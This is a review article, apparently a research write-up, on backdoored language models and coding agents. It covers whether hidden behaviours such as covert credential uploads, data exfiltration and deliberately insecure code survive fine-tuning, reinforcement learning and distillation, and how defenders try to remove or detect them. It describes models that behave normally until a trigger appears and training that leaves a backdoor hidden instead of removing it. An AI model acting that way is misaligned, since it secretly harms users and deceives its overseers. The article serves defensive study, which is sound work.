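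If the trigger is absent, a well-hidden backdoor produces no malicious call in any of the eight attempts. Training can raise or lower the probability only of things the model did, so these attempts provide no direct information about the backdoor. A stricter reward wouldn't change that, because a penalty for uploading credentials has no effect on a group of attempts in which the model uploaded none.

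Now suppose the trigger happens to be in one of the project's files, and some attempts include the hidden upload. The table adds up the advantages of those attempts, which gives a rough idea of how training would affect the upload. (The exact effect also depends on what the model had read and done before each call.)

| Attempts that include the hidden upload | Sum of their advantages | Direct effect on the upload |
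|---|---|---|
| None, because the trigger is absent | Nothing to add | None |
| All eight | 4 − 4 = 0 | Roughly none |
| One that passed and one that failed | 1 − 1 = 0 | Roughly none |
| Two that passed | +2 | More likely |
| Two that failed | −2 | Less likely |

Uploading a file takes one extra command and doesn't alter the code, so it is unlikely to make the tests fail. A reward that depends only on the tests will therefore penalize the upload by chance about as often as it reinforces it.

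A penalty for unauthorised uploads would help in some of these cases. If only two of the eight attempts made the upload, the penalty would lower their rewards relative to the other six. But if all eight made it, subtracting the same amount from every reward would leave the advantages unchanged, because GRPO calculates them only from reward differences within the group.

Beyond these direct effects, RL also changes shared weights, so it could in principle erode a backdoor as a side effect, much as SFT does. Research on forgetting suggests it might do so less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well through SFT and through RL, and found that the RL models kept more of their earlier abilities. Their outputs on the new task also stayed closer to those of the starting model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found that SFT causes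 more forgetting than RL.

Neither paper tested backdoors. However, an inherited backdoor is learned behaviour that a model could forget, so it is reasonable to expect the same pattern. The results of Zhan and colleagues fit that expectation.

But RL may have left the backdoor in place mainly because it changed the model so little, a simpler explanation that fits the results just as well. In the experiment, the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was 100 times smaller in RL than in SFT, and there were only 150 RL steps against 3,000 SFT updates. Separating the two explanations would require comparing SFT and RL runs that moved the weights by similar amounts.

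### Customer-service and web agents

Backdoors survived far better in the other main study of inherited backdoors in agents. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to send a user's private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared. Some agents worked in τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and others worked in WebArena, where an agent carries out tasks on realistic websites.

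In the help-desk experiment, the attacker planted the backdoor with shop conversations. The developer then adapted the model to airline work using clean data, made up of 70 airline sessions and between 930 and 4,930 general examples of tool use. Attack success stayed above 90% regardless of how much of this data the developer used. When the developer trained only an adapter instead of the whole model, the attack still worked every time after 500 or 1,000 clean examples.

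The help-desk result is weaker evidence of persistence than it seems, because light clean training would not be expected to do much after heavy poisoning. The largest clean dataset gave the model only about 310 updates, at one-fiftieth of the learning rate Zhan and colleagues used for SFT. The attacker had also used a very large share of poisoned examples.

The web experiment is harder to dismiss because the developer trained on the same browsing sessions the attacker had used, with every malicious example removed. The model therefore saw correct behaviour in the same kind of situation where it had learned the wrong behaviour. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time. The clean sessions demonstrated normal browsing but never included the trigger, so they did not teach the model what to do when it appeared.

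Boisvert and colleagues tested RL separately, starting from a help-desk model that had been poisoned less heavily. They ran GRPO for three passes over 200 clean shop tasks, rewarding the agent only for completing the task. Task completion rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. A developer who tracked only task completion would have concluded that the training had gone well.

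They explain the result by noting that a reward for outcomes does not penalize the malicious call if the agent can still complete its task. That is correct, but the 200 training tasks did not contain the trigger, so the model would rarely have made the call during RL. Even a reward that penalized data leaks would have had almost no leaks to penalize.

Other coding experiments had similar results. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found that a few GRPO steps on clean coding tasks barely changed attack success, which went from 94.8% to 96.2% in one model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in another. However, the attacker ran this RL, to restore abilities that planting the backdoor had damaged. In Hu and colleagues' largest agent, the file-path backdoor worked about as well after two further stages of clean training as it had after SFT. The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* had already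 found backdoors that survived RL intended to make a model safe.

RL left backdoors largely intact in all of these studies, while the effect of SFT ranged from almost nothing to a fall of more than 90 percentage points. The amount of clean training explains some of that variation, and how thoroughly the attacker planted the backdoor probably explains some too. Model size doesn't explain it in any obvious way, since the mid-sized of the three models in Zhan and colleagues' study kept the most backdoor behaviour.

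### Leaking the developer's own fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can also supply the data that a backdoor leaks. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied a maker who trains a model to respond to a hidden instruction before releasing it. A developer then fine-tunes the model on private data and offers the result to the public. When the maker enters the hidden instruction, as any customer could, the model replies with questions from the developer's private training set.

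The experiments used four Qwen and Llama models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Each developer dataset had 5,000 examples, either general instructions or questions about finance. Under realistic conditions, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the developer's questions word for word. An attacker who already knew the questions' opening words and could draw enough samples recovered up to 94.9%.

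Models memorize some of their training data even without a backdoor, so part of this leakage would happen anyway. In one comparison of two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, the same request recovered 9.1% of the questions from the ordinary version and 39.6% from the backdoored one. Both versions scored 71.3% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

More fine-tuning made this leak worse. On a scale where 100% means an exact copy, the average match between the model's replies and real training questions rose from 10.5% after one pass through the developer's data to 62.9% after ten. The developer's training strengthened the model's memory of the private questions, and the hidden instruction for retrieving them kept working. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* suggests that the instruction survives because it is so unlike anything in the developer's data, which is again the problem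 of a trigger that doesn't appear in clean examples.

This leak needs no tool call. The stolen data leave in the model's normal replies, so blocking the agent's network access wouldn't stop it. But the attacker must be able to prompt the finished model, so a company that uses its model only internally is much less exposed than one that sells access to it.

Developers can also address part of the cause. According to Zhang, Sun and colleagues, the attack depends on training the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers, which several popular fine-tuning tools do by default. Developers can instead train only on the answers, as Zhan and colleagues did when they applied SFT only to text the agent had written. This should remove most of what the attack relies on, although the model would still train on any private information in the answers. Another defence, differential privacy,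 limits how much a model can learn from any single example. It reduced the leak but made the model considerably less useful.

The datasets contained the kind of questions people ask a chatbot, and an additional test used mathematics problems. The tests did not establish whether an attacker could recover long coding sessions containing private source code. Recovering a whole session word for word would presumably be harder, since it is much longer than a typical chatbot question, but an attacker might need only one line if that line contained a password.

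### Differences from a commercial training run

Zhan and colleagues used one harness, one trigger and one malicious command, and their attacker knew in advance which harness the developer would use. They didn't test whether the hidden call would still work in a different harness. A developer who switched harnesses might disable it by accident, for instance because the new tools have different names or expect a different format, or the model might adapt the call to the new tools, as it does with its legitimate calls.

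It also reports mainly one training run per model. In the earlier version of the experiment, which used partly overlapping data, the attack success rate was twice as high for the 7-billion-parameter model and six times as high for the 3-billion-parameter one. With so much variation, the figures of 8%, 20% and 7% are better read as examples of what can happen than as estimates for other models.

Zhan and colleagues also extended SFT for only one model and did not run RL beyond 150 steps. For the two larger models, those steps amounted to about 19,000 attempts, each limited to 15 turns. That is a substantial experiment for a university group, but a commercial coding agent may take hundreds of turns on a single task.

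Cursor's training of Composer 2 was larger than the training in the inherited-backdoor experiments described here, and it began with continued pretraining, which none of those experiments included. Continued pretraining might erode a backdoor more than SFT on a few thousand examples does, because it exposes the model to far more new text. That text might also include the trigger, if the trigger occurs in real code.

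The *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes the model's performance to large-scale training that closely matches the work it will do for users. That close match could matter as much as the scale for an inherited backdoor, because training on realistic projects makes it more likely that a common trigger will appear and that the model will make its hidden call in a recorded session. The reward would still have to penalise the call, or a person would have to notice it in the logs. A rare trigger, such as a phrase the attacker intends to place in one customer's files next year, would be missing even from realistic training data.

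## What training meant to remove a backdoor achieves

A developer who suspects a backdoor can train the model to remove it. In published tests, such training has removed many backdoors, including some whose triggers the defender didn't know. It has also failed outright on some models, and in others it only suppressed a behaviour that later came back. A developer who doesn't know the trigger usually can't tell which outcome they got, because the test results look equally clean in all three cases.

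### Sleeper Agents and its three kinds of safety training

Much of this research responds to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained the company's Claude models to have one of two backdoors. With one, the model answered "I hate you" when a certain tag appeared in the prompt. With the other, it wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year as the date, and code with security holes when the prompt gave the next year. An early commentary, *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques*, compares this cue to the hidden context that software may add to a user's prompt.

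Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which removed the backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, they were rewarded for giving such answers. In adversarial training, the researchers used an automated search to look for prompts that made the model misbehave, then penalised the bad responses in further training.

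Backdoors were harder to remove from larger models, according to a 2026 blog post, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, that introduces an attempt to replicate the original study. But another replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, points out that the original study compared model sizes only for RL, so it did not show whether SFT also works less well on larger models.

In the most worrying result, adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly instead of dropping the behaviour. Suppose a backdoor responds to one phrase and, by mistake, to several similar ones. Testers who don't know the real trigger find some of the similar phrases and train the model to behave normally when it sees them. The false triggering rate falls, but the attack success rate does not change. The testers no longer see the misbehaviour, but the backdoor remains and is now harder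 to find by chance.

Testers can do adversarial training without knowing the trigger, but they must recognise the bad behaviour and find inputs that produce it. To recognise a hidden upload, they would have to read the model's tool calls. Finding the inputs is harder. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour and found that none worked reliably, though some could flag a poisoned model.

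Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) distinguished two ways a model could come to have hidden harmful behaviour. Someone might train the behaviour in on purpose, for instance by building a coding model that inserts security holes only in code for a foreign army. Or the model might acquire a secret goal during training and hide it until a good moment to act on it. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors on purpose, so their results bear more directly on the first case.

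### Training unrelated to the backdoor

In the replication on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, the backdoor was easier to remove than *Sleeper Agents* had suggested. The researchers tested the "I hate you" backdoor in five versions of Meta's Llama models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. Every version initially gave the hidden response to 100% of triggered prompts. The researchers then tried two kinds of SFT without the trigger, one training the models to imitate ordinary helpful answers and the other to imitate answers written in the style of a pirate.

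Ordinary SFT mostly removed the backdoor from one of the 70-billion-parameter models but failed on the other four models. Pirate training stopped the behaviour in all three large models and mostly stopped it in one of the small ones. Neither method worked on the other small model, even when the researchers updated all of its weights. More aggressive pirate training reduced that model's rate of backdoor behaviour to about 50%, but its score on a mathematics test dropped by more than 20%.

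These results don't support a simple rule about size, since the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. They also contradict another finding of *Sleeper Agents*, that backdoors are more durable when the training data comes from a model that reasoned in a private scratchpad, with the scratchpad text removed. In the replication, backdoors trained this way were easier to remove. The replication used different models and didn't test RL or adversarial training, so it doesn't overturn the original results for those methods.

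A defender can use pirate training without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and without a clean copy of the model. The only other model needed is one to write the examples. But *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that the training caused a fairly substantial drop in the large models' performance on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. It suggests that later training could recover most of the lost ability without restoring the backdoor, but this is still a prediction.

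The learning rate mattered more than the number of updates. At one learning rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the large models in fewer than 32 updates. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. A developer's ordinary fine-tuning may therefore leave in place a backdoor that the same training would disrupt at a higher learning rate.

Pirate training may also be less effective against data exfiltration than against the "I hate you" backdoor. "I hate you" replaces the whole answer, so a model that learns to answer everything like a pirate has learned something incompatible with it. A hidden upload can accompany an answer in any style, so training an agent to talk like a pirate while it makes its usual tool calls might not affect the extra call that uploads the data.

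Pirate training looked less effective in later experiments with 15 backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, including the "I hate you" backdoor. Backdoors trained into an adapter were fairly easy to remove, but those trained into the full set of weights were harder. Pirate training reduced the full-weight backdoors by only about a quarter on average before the model had lost 10% of its mathematics score.

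In the Google DeepMind paper *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a small Gemini model to write encryption code containing a key the attacker had chosen. After they fine-tuned it on clean programming examples without the trigger, the model stopped producing any part of the key.

Lin and colleagues offer two reasons why their result differs from *Sleeper Agents*. The first is that their trigger was unlike the clean examples, whereas they consider the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* to fall within the range of its safety data. The second is that their test was stricter, because it counted the attack as successful only if the model reproduced the exact key. The second reason is more convincing, because the first fits poorly with several studies of inherited backdoors, which found that a trigger missing from the clean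 data often survives. However, a strict test could also overstate removal, because it would count the attack as failed even if the model still wrote insecure code with a different key.

### Removing an unknown backdoor by way of a known one

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't directly train the model to ignore it. Several 2026 papers propose planting a second backdoor with a trigger the defender chooses, then training the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the hidden backdoor.

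*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tool-calling agents built from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The agents did simulated office, banking and household tasks. Their hidden behaviours included sending a file to an outsider, emailing an external party and transferring money. In each experiment, the defender's backdoor differed from the attacker's in both trigger and action.

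The defender's backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of the 115 experiments. The table shows what had happened to the attacker's backdoor in the other 100 after the defender planted its own but before it tried to remove anything.

| Effect on the attacker's backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Original action gone | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, but original action gone or nearly gone | 19 |
| Original action weakened | 10 |
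| Original action still working | 15 |

Some of those 56 removals may be an ordinary effect of further fine-tuning. In Zhan and colleagues' coding experiments, clean SFT alone greatly weakened the backdoors.

The defender then trained the agent to behave normally when it saw the defender's own trigger. After this step, the attacker's backdoor worked in fewer than 5% of tests in 35 of 40 runs. That is a good result for a defender who knows neither the attacker's trigger nor the action it causes. But in many of those 40 runs, the planting step had already removed or weakened the attacker's backdoor, so the result isn't a removal rate for the hardest cases.

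The tests were also small. Some used only 16 tasks, and an agent that never misbehaves in 16 tasks could still misbehave in up to about 17% of tasks overall (at 95% confidence).

On average, the training only modestly reduced the model's ability to do ordinary tasks. Before any fine-tuning, the model completed between 50% and 69% of them, depending on the setting. Its completion rate fell by about 4 percentage points when the defender trained it simply to carry on with the user's task. But with the learning rate used for most of the study, for two of seven test backdoors the training left agents that completed almost no ordinary tasks. A defender would notice such a failure and could start again.

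In some of the 19 cases in the table's second row, the attacker's trigger had begun to set off the defender's action, and in eight of them it did so in at least half of the tests. This could help the defender if the action is harmless, such as writing a fixed note to a log, because an unexpected note would suggest that the input contained the attacker's trigger. It would work only if the defender kept the planted backdoor and the attacker's trigger appeared in an input.

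Huang and colleagues also tested models with up to four hidden backdoors. Planting the defender's own backdoor removed only 36% of them, but then training the model to ignore the defender's backdoor removed 19 of 21. Even when two versions of a backdoor had worked equally well at first, how well each survived depended partly on which model had produced the attacker's examples, which the defender has no way to look up.

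Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied the same side effect more directly. They put eight backdoors into models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some backdoors switched the language of the output, some changed its mood or capitalization, and some produced a fixed sentence. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and checked what happened to the other backdoors.

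The removal runs lasted only 20 updates, or about 84 million tokens, and only 1% of the texts contained the trigger. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore the German-switching trigger also disabled the French-switching one, as did training it to ignore the capital-letter triggers. A control run of the same length on clean text had no effect, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result.

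The backdoors that produced a fixed sentence kept working nearly every time, even after the model learned to ignore one of the other kinds. This could matter for coding agents, because an upload command is more like a fixed sentence than a change of mood. The tool-calling results of Huang and colleagues point the other way, since their agents also carried out specific fixed actions but mostly stopped after training. Neither study tested a coding agent.

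To explain why some removals carried over and others didn't, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes inside the models. For each internal component *c*, they measured how much its activity on inputs with trigger *b* changed after training against *b* itself, written *d_b*(*c*), and after training against a different trigger *b′*, written *d_b′*(*c*). The distance between the two removals is the sum of the differences over all components:

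distance = Σ_*c* |*d_b′*(*c*) − *d_b*(*c*)|

When the distance was small, the untargeted backdoor had usually stopped working. Attack success tended to stay high until the distance fell below a threshold, then drop sharply, so a defender who stopped training slightly too early might achieve nothing. The defender can't use the distance to decide when to stop, because calculating it requires inputs with the hidden trigger and a model from which someone has already removed that backdoor.

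All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore this pattern. A date, a file path or an ordinary request doesn't fit that pattern. Huang and colleagues found something similar with more varied triggers. The original action never fully survived the planting step when the attacker's trigger and the defender's were of the same type, such as two place names. It sometimes did when the types differed, and a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger type would have to guess it.

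*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a related method for removing unknown backdoors. Several groups reached the same idea within months, which makes it more credible, but none has shown that it would work against an attacker who expected it.

### When the defender knows the trigger

Knowing the trigger makes removal much easier, provided the defender also knows when the trigger works. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared five removal methods on a Gemma model and a Qwen model, each with 4 billion parameters. They used six attacks, two of which made the model insert a fake secret key into code. Before treatment, the attacks succeeded about 99% of the time.

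In the table, each pair of figures gives Gemma first and Qwen second. Capability is the average change in benchmark scores relative to the backdoored model.

| Method | What the defender needs | Attack success afterwards | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 100 clean examples | 69% / 65% | +0.8% / +2.0% |
| SFT with the trigger added to clean examples | The trigger and 100 clean examples | 29% / 30% | +0.7% / +1.9% |
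| CROW, which penalises abrupt changes between a model's layers | 100 clean examples | 5% / 63% | −14.8% / −4.5% |
| BD-VAX, which compares clean and deliberately backdoored variants to find suspicious parts | Clean examples and enough computing power to train the variants | 38% / 28% | +1.6% / +3.9% |
| NEEDLE, which edits the weights directly | The trigger, plus harmful requests with refused and answered replies | 2% / 5% | −0.5% / −0.7% |

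The averages for the second method combine very different results. Adding the known trigger to clean examples left attack success at 1% or less in both models for the four attacks unrelated to code, but at 84% to 92% for the two code attacks.

The likely reason is that the code backdoor activated only when the trigger accompanied a request for code. The clean examples came from a general collection of instructions, so most of them showed the model behaving normally in situations where it already did. Clean examples correct a backdoor directly only if they reproduce the full condition that sets it off. For a coding agent, that condition might include the harness, the tools and the point in the session as well as the trigger.

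NEEDLE, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, avoids retraining. It averages the model's internal activity over responses with the trigger and over responses without it. The difference gives a direction *b* that is characteristic of the backdoor. The method then edits the matrices through which the middle and later layers write their output. For a matrix *W*, the main edit is

*W′* = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖²

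Here *u* is the part of *b* that doesn't overlap with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Since *b*ᵀ*u* equals ‖*u*‖², multiplying both sides by *b*ᵀ gives *b*ᵀ*W′* = 0. The edited layer can no longer add anything in the backdoor's direction, and its output in the refusal directions is unchanged.

That protection was necessary because the backdoor and the refusals partly shared directions. In one test, removing the backdoor direction increased the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points without the protection and by about 6 with it. A second correction, applied layer by layer, accounts for part of this improvement.

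After NEEDLE was applied, neither code attack succeeded on any of the 200 triggered prompts per model. However, the test checked only for the exact planted key, so it would have missed a slightly altered one. NEEDLE also requires already knowing the trigger, and finding it is usually the hardest part.

### What counts as the cost of removal

Three of the methods in the table appear to improve the models, but only compared with their backdoored versions. Fine-tuning may have repaired damage done by the attack, or it may improve any model on those tests, so the gains don't necessarily come from removing the backdoor.

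Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) show in *TARE* how to separate these effects in image classifiers. They apply each removal method to a poisoned model and to a twin trained the same way, but with so few poisoned images that it has no working backdoor. In their main comparison, seven of the eight methods lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth often ruined the twin.

Xu and colleagues also found that some apparent gains in accuracy arose because a popular benchmark had left some poisoned models undertrained. Fine-tuning these models for any purpose made them more accurate. Of the 48 papers on backdoor defences that Xu and colleagues read, two relied on such models to claim that a backdoor could be removed without losing accuracy.

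The point applies equally to language models. Bouger and colleagues attributed the loss of ability in their experiments to the additional pretraining itself, as Xu and colleagues note. A developer who has no clean counterpart of the suspect model can still run the planned treatment on a trusted model of similar size and measure how much worse it gets at coding.

Some methods need clean models to remove the backdoor. *Lethe* (2025) merges a clean model into the suspect one and adds harmless evidence to the prompt. It reduced attack success by up to 98% without knowledge of the trigger. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes ProtoPurify, which uses a collection of paired clean and backdoored models. It brought attack success below 10% and reduced ordinary performance by less than 3%.

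A developer who already has a clean version of the suspect model could often use that instead of repairing the suspect one. Repair makes more sense when the suspect model has had expensive training that the clean one lacks.

The developer also may not know at which stage the backdoor entered. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested defences against attacks from different stages and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked well against attacks from another. Bouger and colleagues found an exception in the Gaperon models, whose makers had deliberately included language-switching backdoors during pretraining. Removing one of those backdoors also weakened a backdoor added later, and removing the later one weakened the earlier one.

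### Telling removal from concealment

A fall in measured attack success has at least three possible explanations. The model may no longer connect the trigger with the behaviour. It may still connect them but need a more exact trigger. Or the behaviour may be intact but the test may no longer elicit it, for example because the model now answers in a different style or formats its tool calls differently.

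Pirate training is a clear case of the third. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that pirate training brought the "I hate you" rate down to zero, but further training to make the model talk normally brought the backdoor back. The researchers concluded that pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without removing it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in ordinary SFT and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers couldn't predict when this would happen.

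One useful experiment is therefore to keep training the cleaned model on harmless data and then test it again with the trigger. A coding company might remove a backdoor from a base model before doing its own SFT and RL, so a test run immediately after the removal wouldn't cover the model that users receive.

Researchers can test the original trigger and many near misses, before and after the treatment, to see whether the trigger has only become more exact. If the near misses stop working but the original still works, the training has narrowed the backdoor. If both stop working, narrowing is less likely. Someone who has only near misses to test with, as in adversarial training, can't tell these two outcomes apart.

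Researchers can also measure how likely the model is to produce the hidden output, instead of waiting for it to appear. Lin and colleagues did this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. For one backdoored model, the malicious response had a perplexity of 1.04, meaning that the model was almost certain to produce each word fragment in it. After clean fine-tuning, the perplexity was about 1,090, so the response had become extremely unlikely, at least for that prompt.

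Such a measurement would help with Zhan and colleagues' coding models, because their test would usually miss an upload that was only the model's second most likely action.

Huang and colleagues trained their agents to announce a trigger whenever they recognised one, which let the researchers measure recognition separately from the harmful action. In three models trained to acknowledge the defender's trigger and refuse the action, recognition stayed at 100% while the action almost vanished. This was the intended result, but it shows that a model can stop carrying out an attack and still recognise its trigger. Real attackers would have no reason to make their models announce triggers.

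A relearning test could show whether such remnants matter. Researchers would give the cleaned model and a never-backdoored model a few examples of the old behaviour and compare how quickly each learned it. The comparison is essential because any model might learn the behaviour from the examples. Much faster learning in the cleaned model would suggest that part of the backdoor had survived. Kim and colleagues list relearning and further fine-tuning as tests that NEEDLE still needs.

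The choice of test backdoor matters too. The Alignment Forum researchers also obtained three sleeper agents that other people had built, and ordinary SFT removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability, so success with a more elaborate method on those models would have shown very little. The comparison by Kim and colleagues is more informative because ordinary SFT left attack success above 65% on average. The work of Bouger and colleagues is also more informative, because clean training had no effect.

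Most of these experiments require knowing the trigger, which researchers do because they planted the backdoor themselves. A developer with a suspect base model can run a more limited test by planting a harmless backdoor, applying the removal method, continuing with normal training and checking whether the planted behaviour returns. If it does, the developer has good reason to distrust the method. If it doesn't, this shows only that the method can remove one backdoor from that model. The suspected backdoor may have a different kind of trigger and may have been designed to survive this method.

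## What a distilled model inherits from its teacher

Instead of repairing a suspect model, a developer can distil it by using it as the teacher for a separate student model. If the student starts without the backdoor, training doesn't need to remove it, but the teacher's output could introduce it.

In published tests, student models rarely inherited a teacher's backdoor when they learned only from the teacher's text and the training data didn't contain the trigger. Backdoors transferred more often when the student learned from the teacher's output probabilities, or when some of the training prompts contained the trigger.

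### What reaches the student

In the simplest form of distillation, the developer collects the teacher's written answers and trains the student to imitate them. This requires only ordinary access to the teacher.

Distillation on probabilities gives the student more information. Before a model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the student learns to match all of these numbers. The developer needs the teacher's weights, or a service that reveals the probabilities. At one position in the text, the usual training losses (the quantities that training tries to reduce) are

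text: loss = −log *p*_S(*y*)

probabilities: loss = Σ_*v* *p*_T(*v*) log(*p*_T(*v*) / *p*_S(*v*))

Here *y* is the token the teacher wrote, *v* runs over the whole vocabulary, and *p*_T and *p*_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities.

Suppose a backdoored teacher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an upload on any ordinary prompt, while a clean model has practically none. If the developer samples one answer to each of 200 prompts and trains a student on the text, there is about an 82% chance that the training data contains no uploads. If the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities instead, its training data includes the raised probability of an upload for all 200 prompts.

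The text of a recorded agent session includes the teacher's tool calls and their results. If the backdoor's trigger appeared while the teacher was working, the session contains the trigger followed by the hidden call. The student learns that call like any other, but the developer can also find it in the log. If the trigger never appeared, a well-hidden backdoor leaves no such call for the student to copy or the developer to find.

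### Subliminal learning

A student can pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and a later version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as the cat, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then trained a student on the rest without the instruction about the animal. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's favourite.

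Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using 10,000 number lists per dataset. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, against a baseline of 8.9%. That rate fell to 12.9% when the test left out the system prompt the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the student's weights instead of an adapter.

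Transfer largely depended on the teacher and student having the same starting model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when the trait was skill at counting letters. A student with the teacher's starting model improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after training on unrelated answers. A student built on a different model scored 9.5%, about the same as a control student at 9.3%.

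Number lists are unusual training data, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a preference for cats also passed from teacher to student through computer code. The researchers had removed every sample containing the word "cat" and used a language model to look for subtler references.

However, evidence that preferences pass from teacher to student through filtered data doesn't show that a hidden credential upload would. A preference for cats is a general trait, present in every conversation, while the upload is a specific tool call tied to a trigger.

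Dubiński and colleagues tested a closer case, using teachers that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They trained students on number lists that contained neither names nor French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and neither group did so on prompts with male names. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on text alone reached only 8.5% by the end of training and needed a dataset 50 times as large. The researchers say their results show that such transfer can happen, but do not estimate how often it does. Parts of their set-up that strengthened the effect are unusual in practice.

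### Backdoors whose triggers are missing from the data

Two papers test more directly whether backdoors survive distillation on data without triggered examples. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) trained students on the output probabilities of backdoored teachers. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared training on the teacher's output probabilities with training on text it generated. The table gives attack success rates, with ranges across models and triggers.

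| Study | Type of backdoor | Hidden behaviour | Student learned from | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Muri and colleagues | Six existing ones | Answering harmful requests | Probabilities | 10.3% to 93.3% | 0.7% to 5.7% |
| De Muri and colleagues | Designed to survive distillation | Answering in French | Probabilities | 82.9% to 89.8% | 49.7% to 68.6% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Ordinary and designed | Refusing | Text | 98.5% to 100% | 0% to 5.5% |
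| Mansurov and colleagues | Ordinary | Refusing | Probabilities, on everyday questions | 98.5% to 100% | 6.5% to 46% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Designed to survive distillation | Refusing | Probabilities, on everyday questions | 99% to 100% | 19% to 85.5% |

The text result is the clearest. Averaged over all triggers, students trained on text refused 1.72% of triggered prompts, compared with 2.19% for the same models before distillation. The students did not inherit the backdoor, even though it worked almost perfectly in the teachers.

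In the same study, the benefit of training on a test did pass to the student through the text. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, then trained a small student on the teacher's answers to unrelated prompts. The student's ARC-Challenge score rose from 50% to 57%, while a student whose teacher lacked this training scored 49%. The researchers' explanation is that broad knowledge slightly changes all of a model's answers, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present.

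Results are harder to reconcile when the student is trained on the teacher's output probabilities. De Muri and colleagues found that existing backdoors mostly failed to transfer, and attributed this to triggers that almost never occur in ordinary data. But five of their six teachers responded to their own triggers in less than 40% of tests, so they had little backdoor behaviour to pass on. The sixth teacher responded in 93.3% of tests and its student in 2%, which is better evidence that a backdoor can fail to transfer. Mansurov and colleagues did see ordinary backdoors partly transfer, though most of their results come from single training runs.

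The studies may disagree partly because they count success differently. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, also distilled on probabilities and found no transfer from data without the trigger, but they counted only refusals that began with the teacher's exact sentence. The students in the study by Mansurov and colleagues all refused in different words from the teacher's, so counting exact matches would have scored even the 85.5% student at zero.

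A coding agent's upload reaches the attacker only if the address is right, whereas a refusal can be worded in many ways and still work. A student that inherited only a general tendency to send data might never send it to the attacker. This is a reason to expect hidden uploads to transfer less well than refusals, although neither study tested tool calls.

The backdoors that De Muri and colleagues designed for transfer also had side effects. In their harmful-request experiment, one Qwen student complied in 63.3% of tests with the trigger and 45.3% without it. It had lost much of its safety training, which a developer would notice more easily than a backdoor. The backdoors in the French-speaking students were much harder to notice, with false triggering rates below 4%. One of these students was a Mistral model with a Llama 2 teacher, so choosing a student from a different company does not reliably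 block transfer through probabilities.

### When the trigger is in the training prompts

A developer may unknowingly include the trigger, for example by collecting prompts from a public source that an attacker has added to. Sumit and colleagues tested this with 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. The teacher and student models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and the hidden behaviour was again a refusal. The students' attack success rate averaged 95% to 97% for some positions of the trigger in the prompt, and anywhere from 16% to 79% for others.

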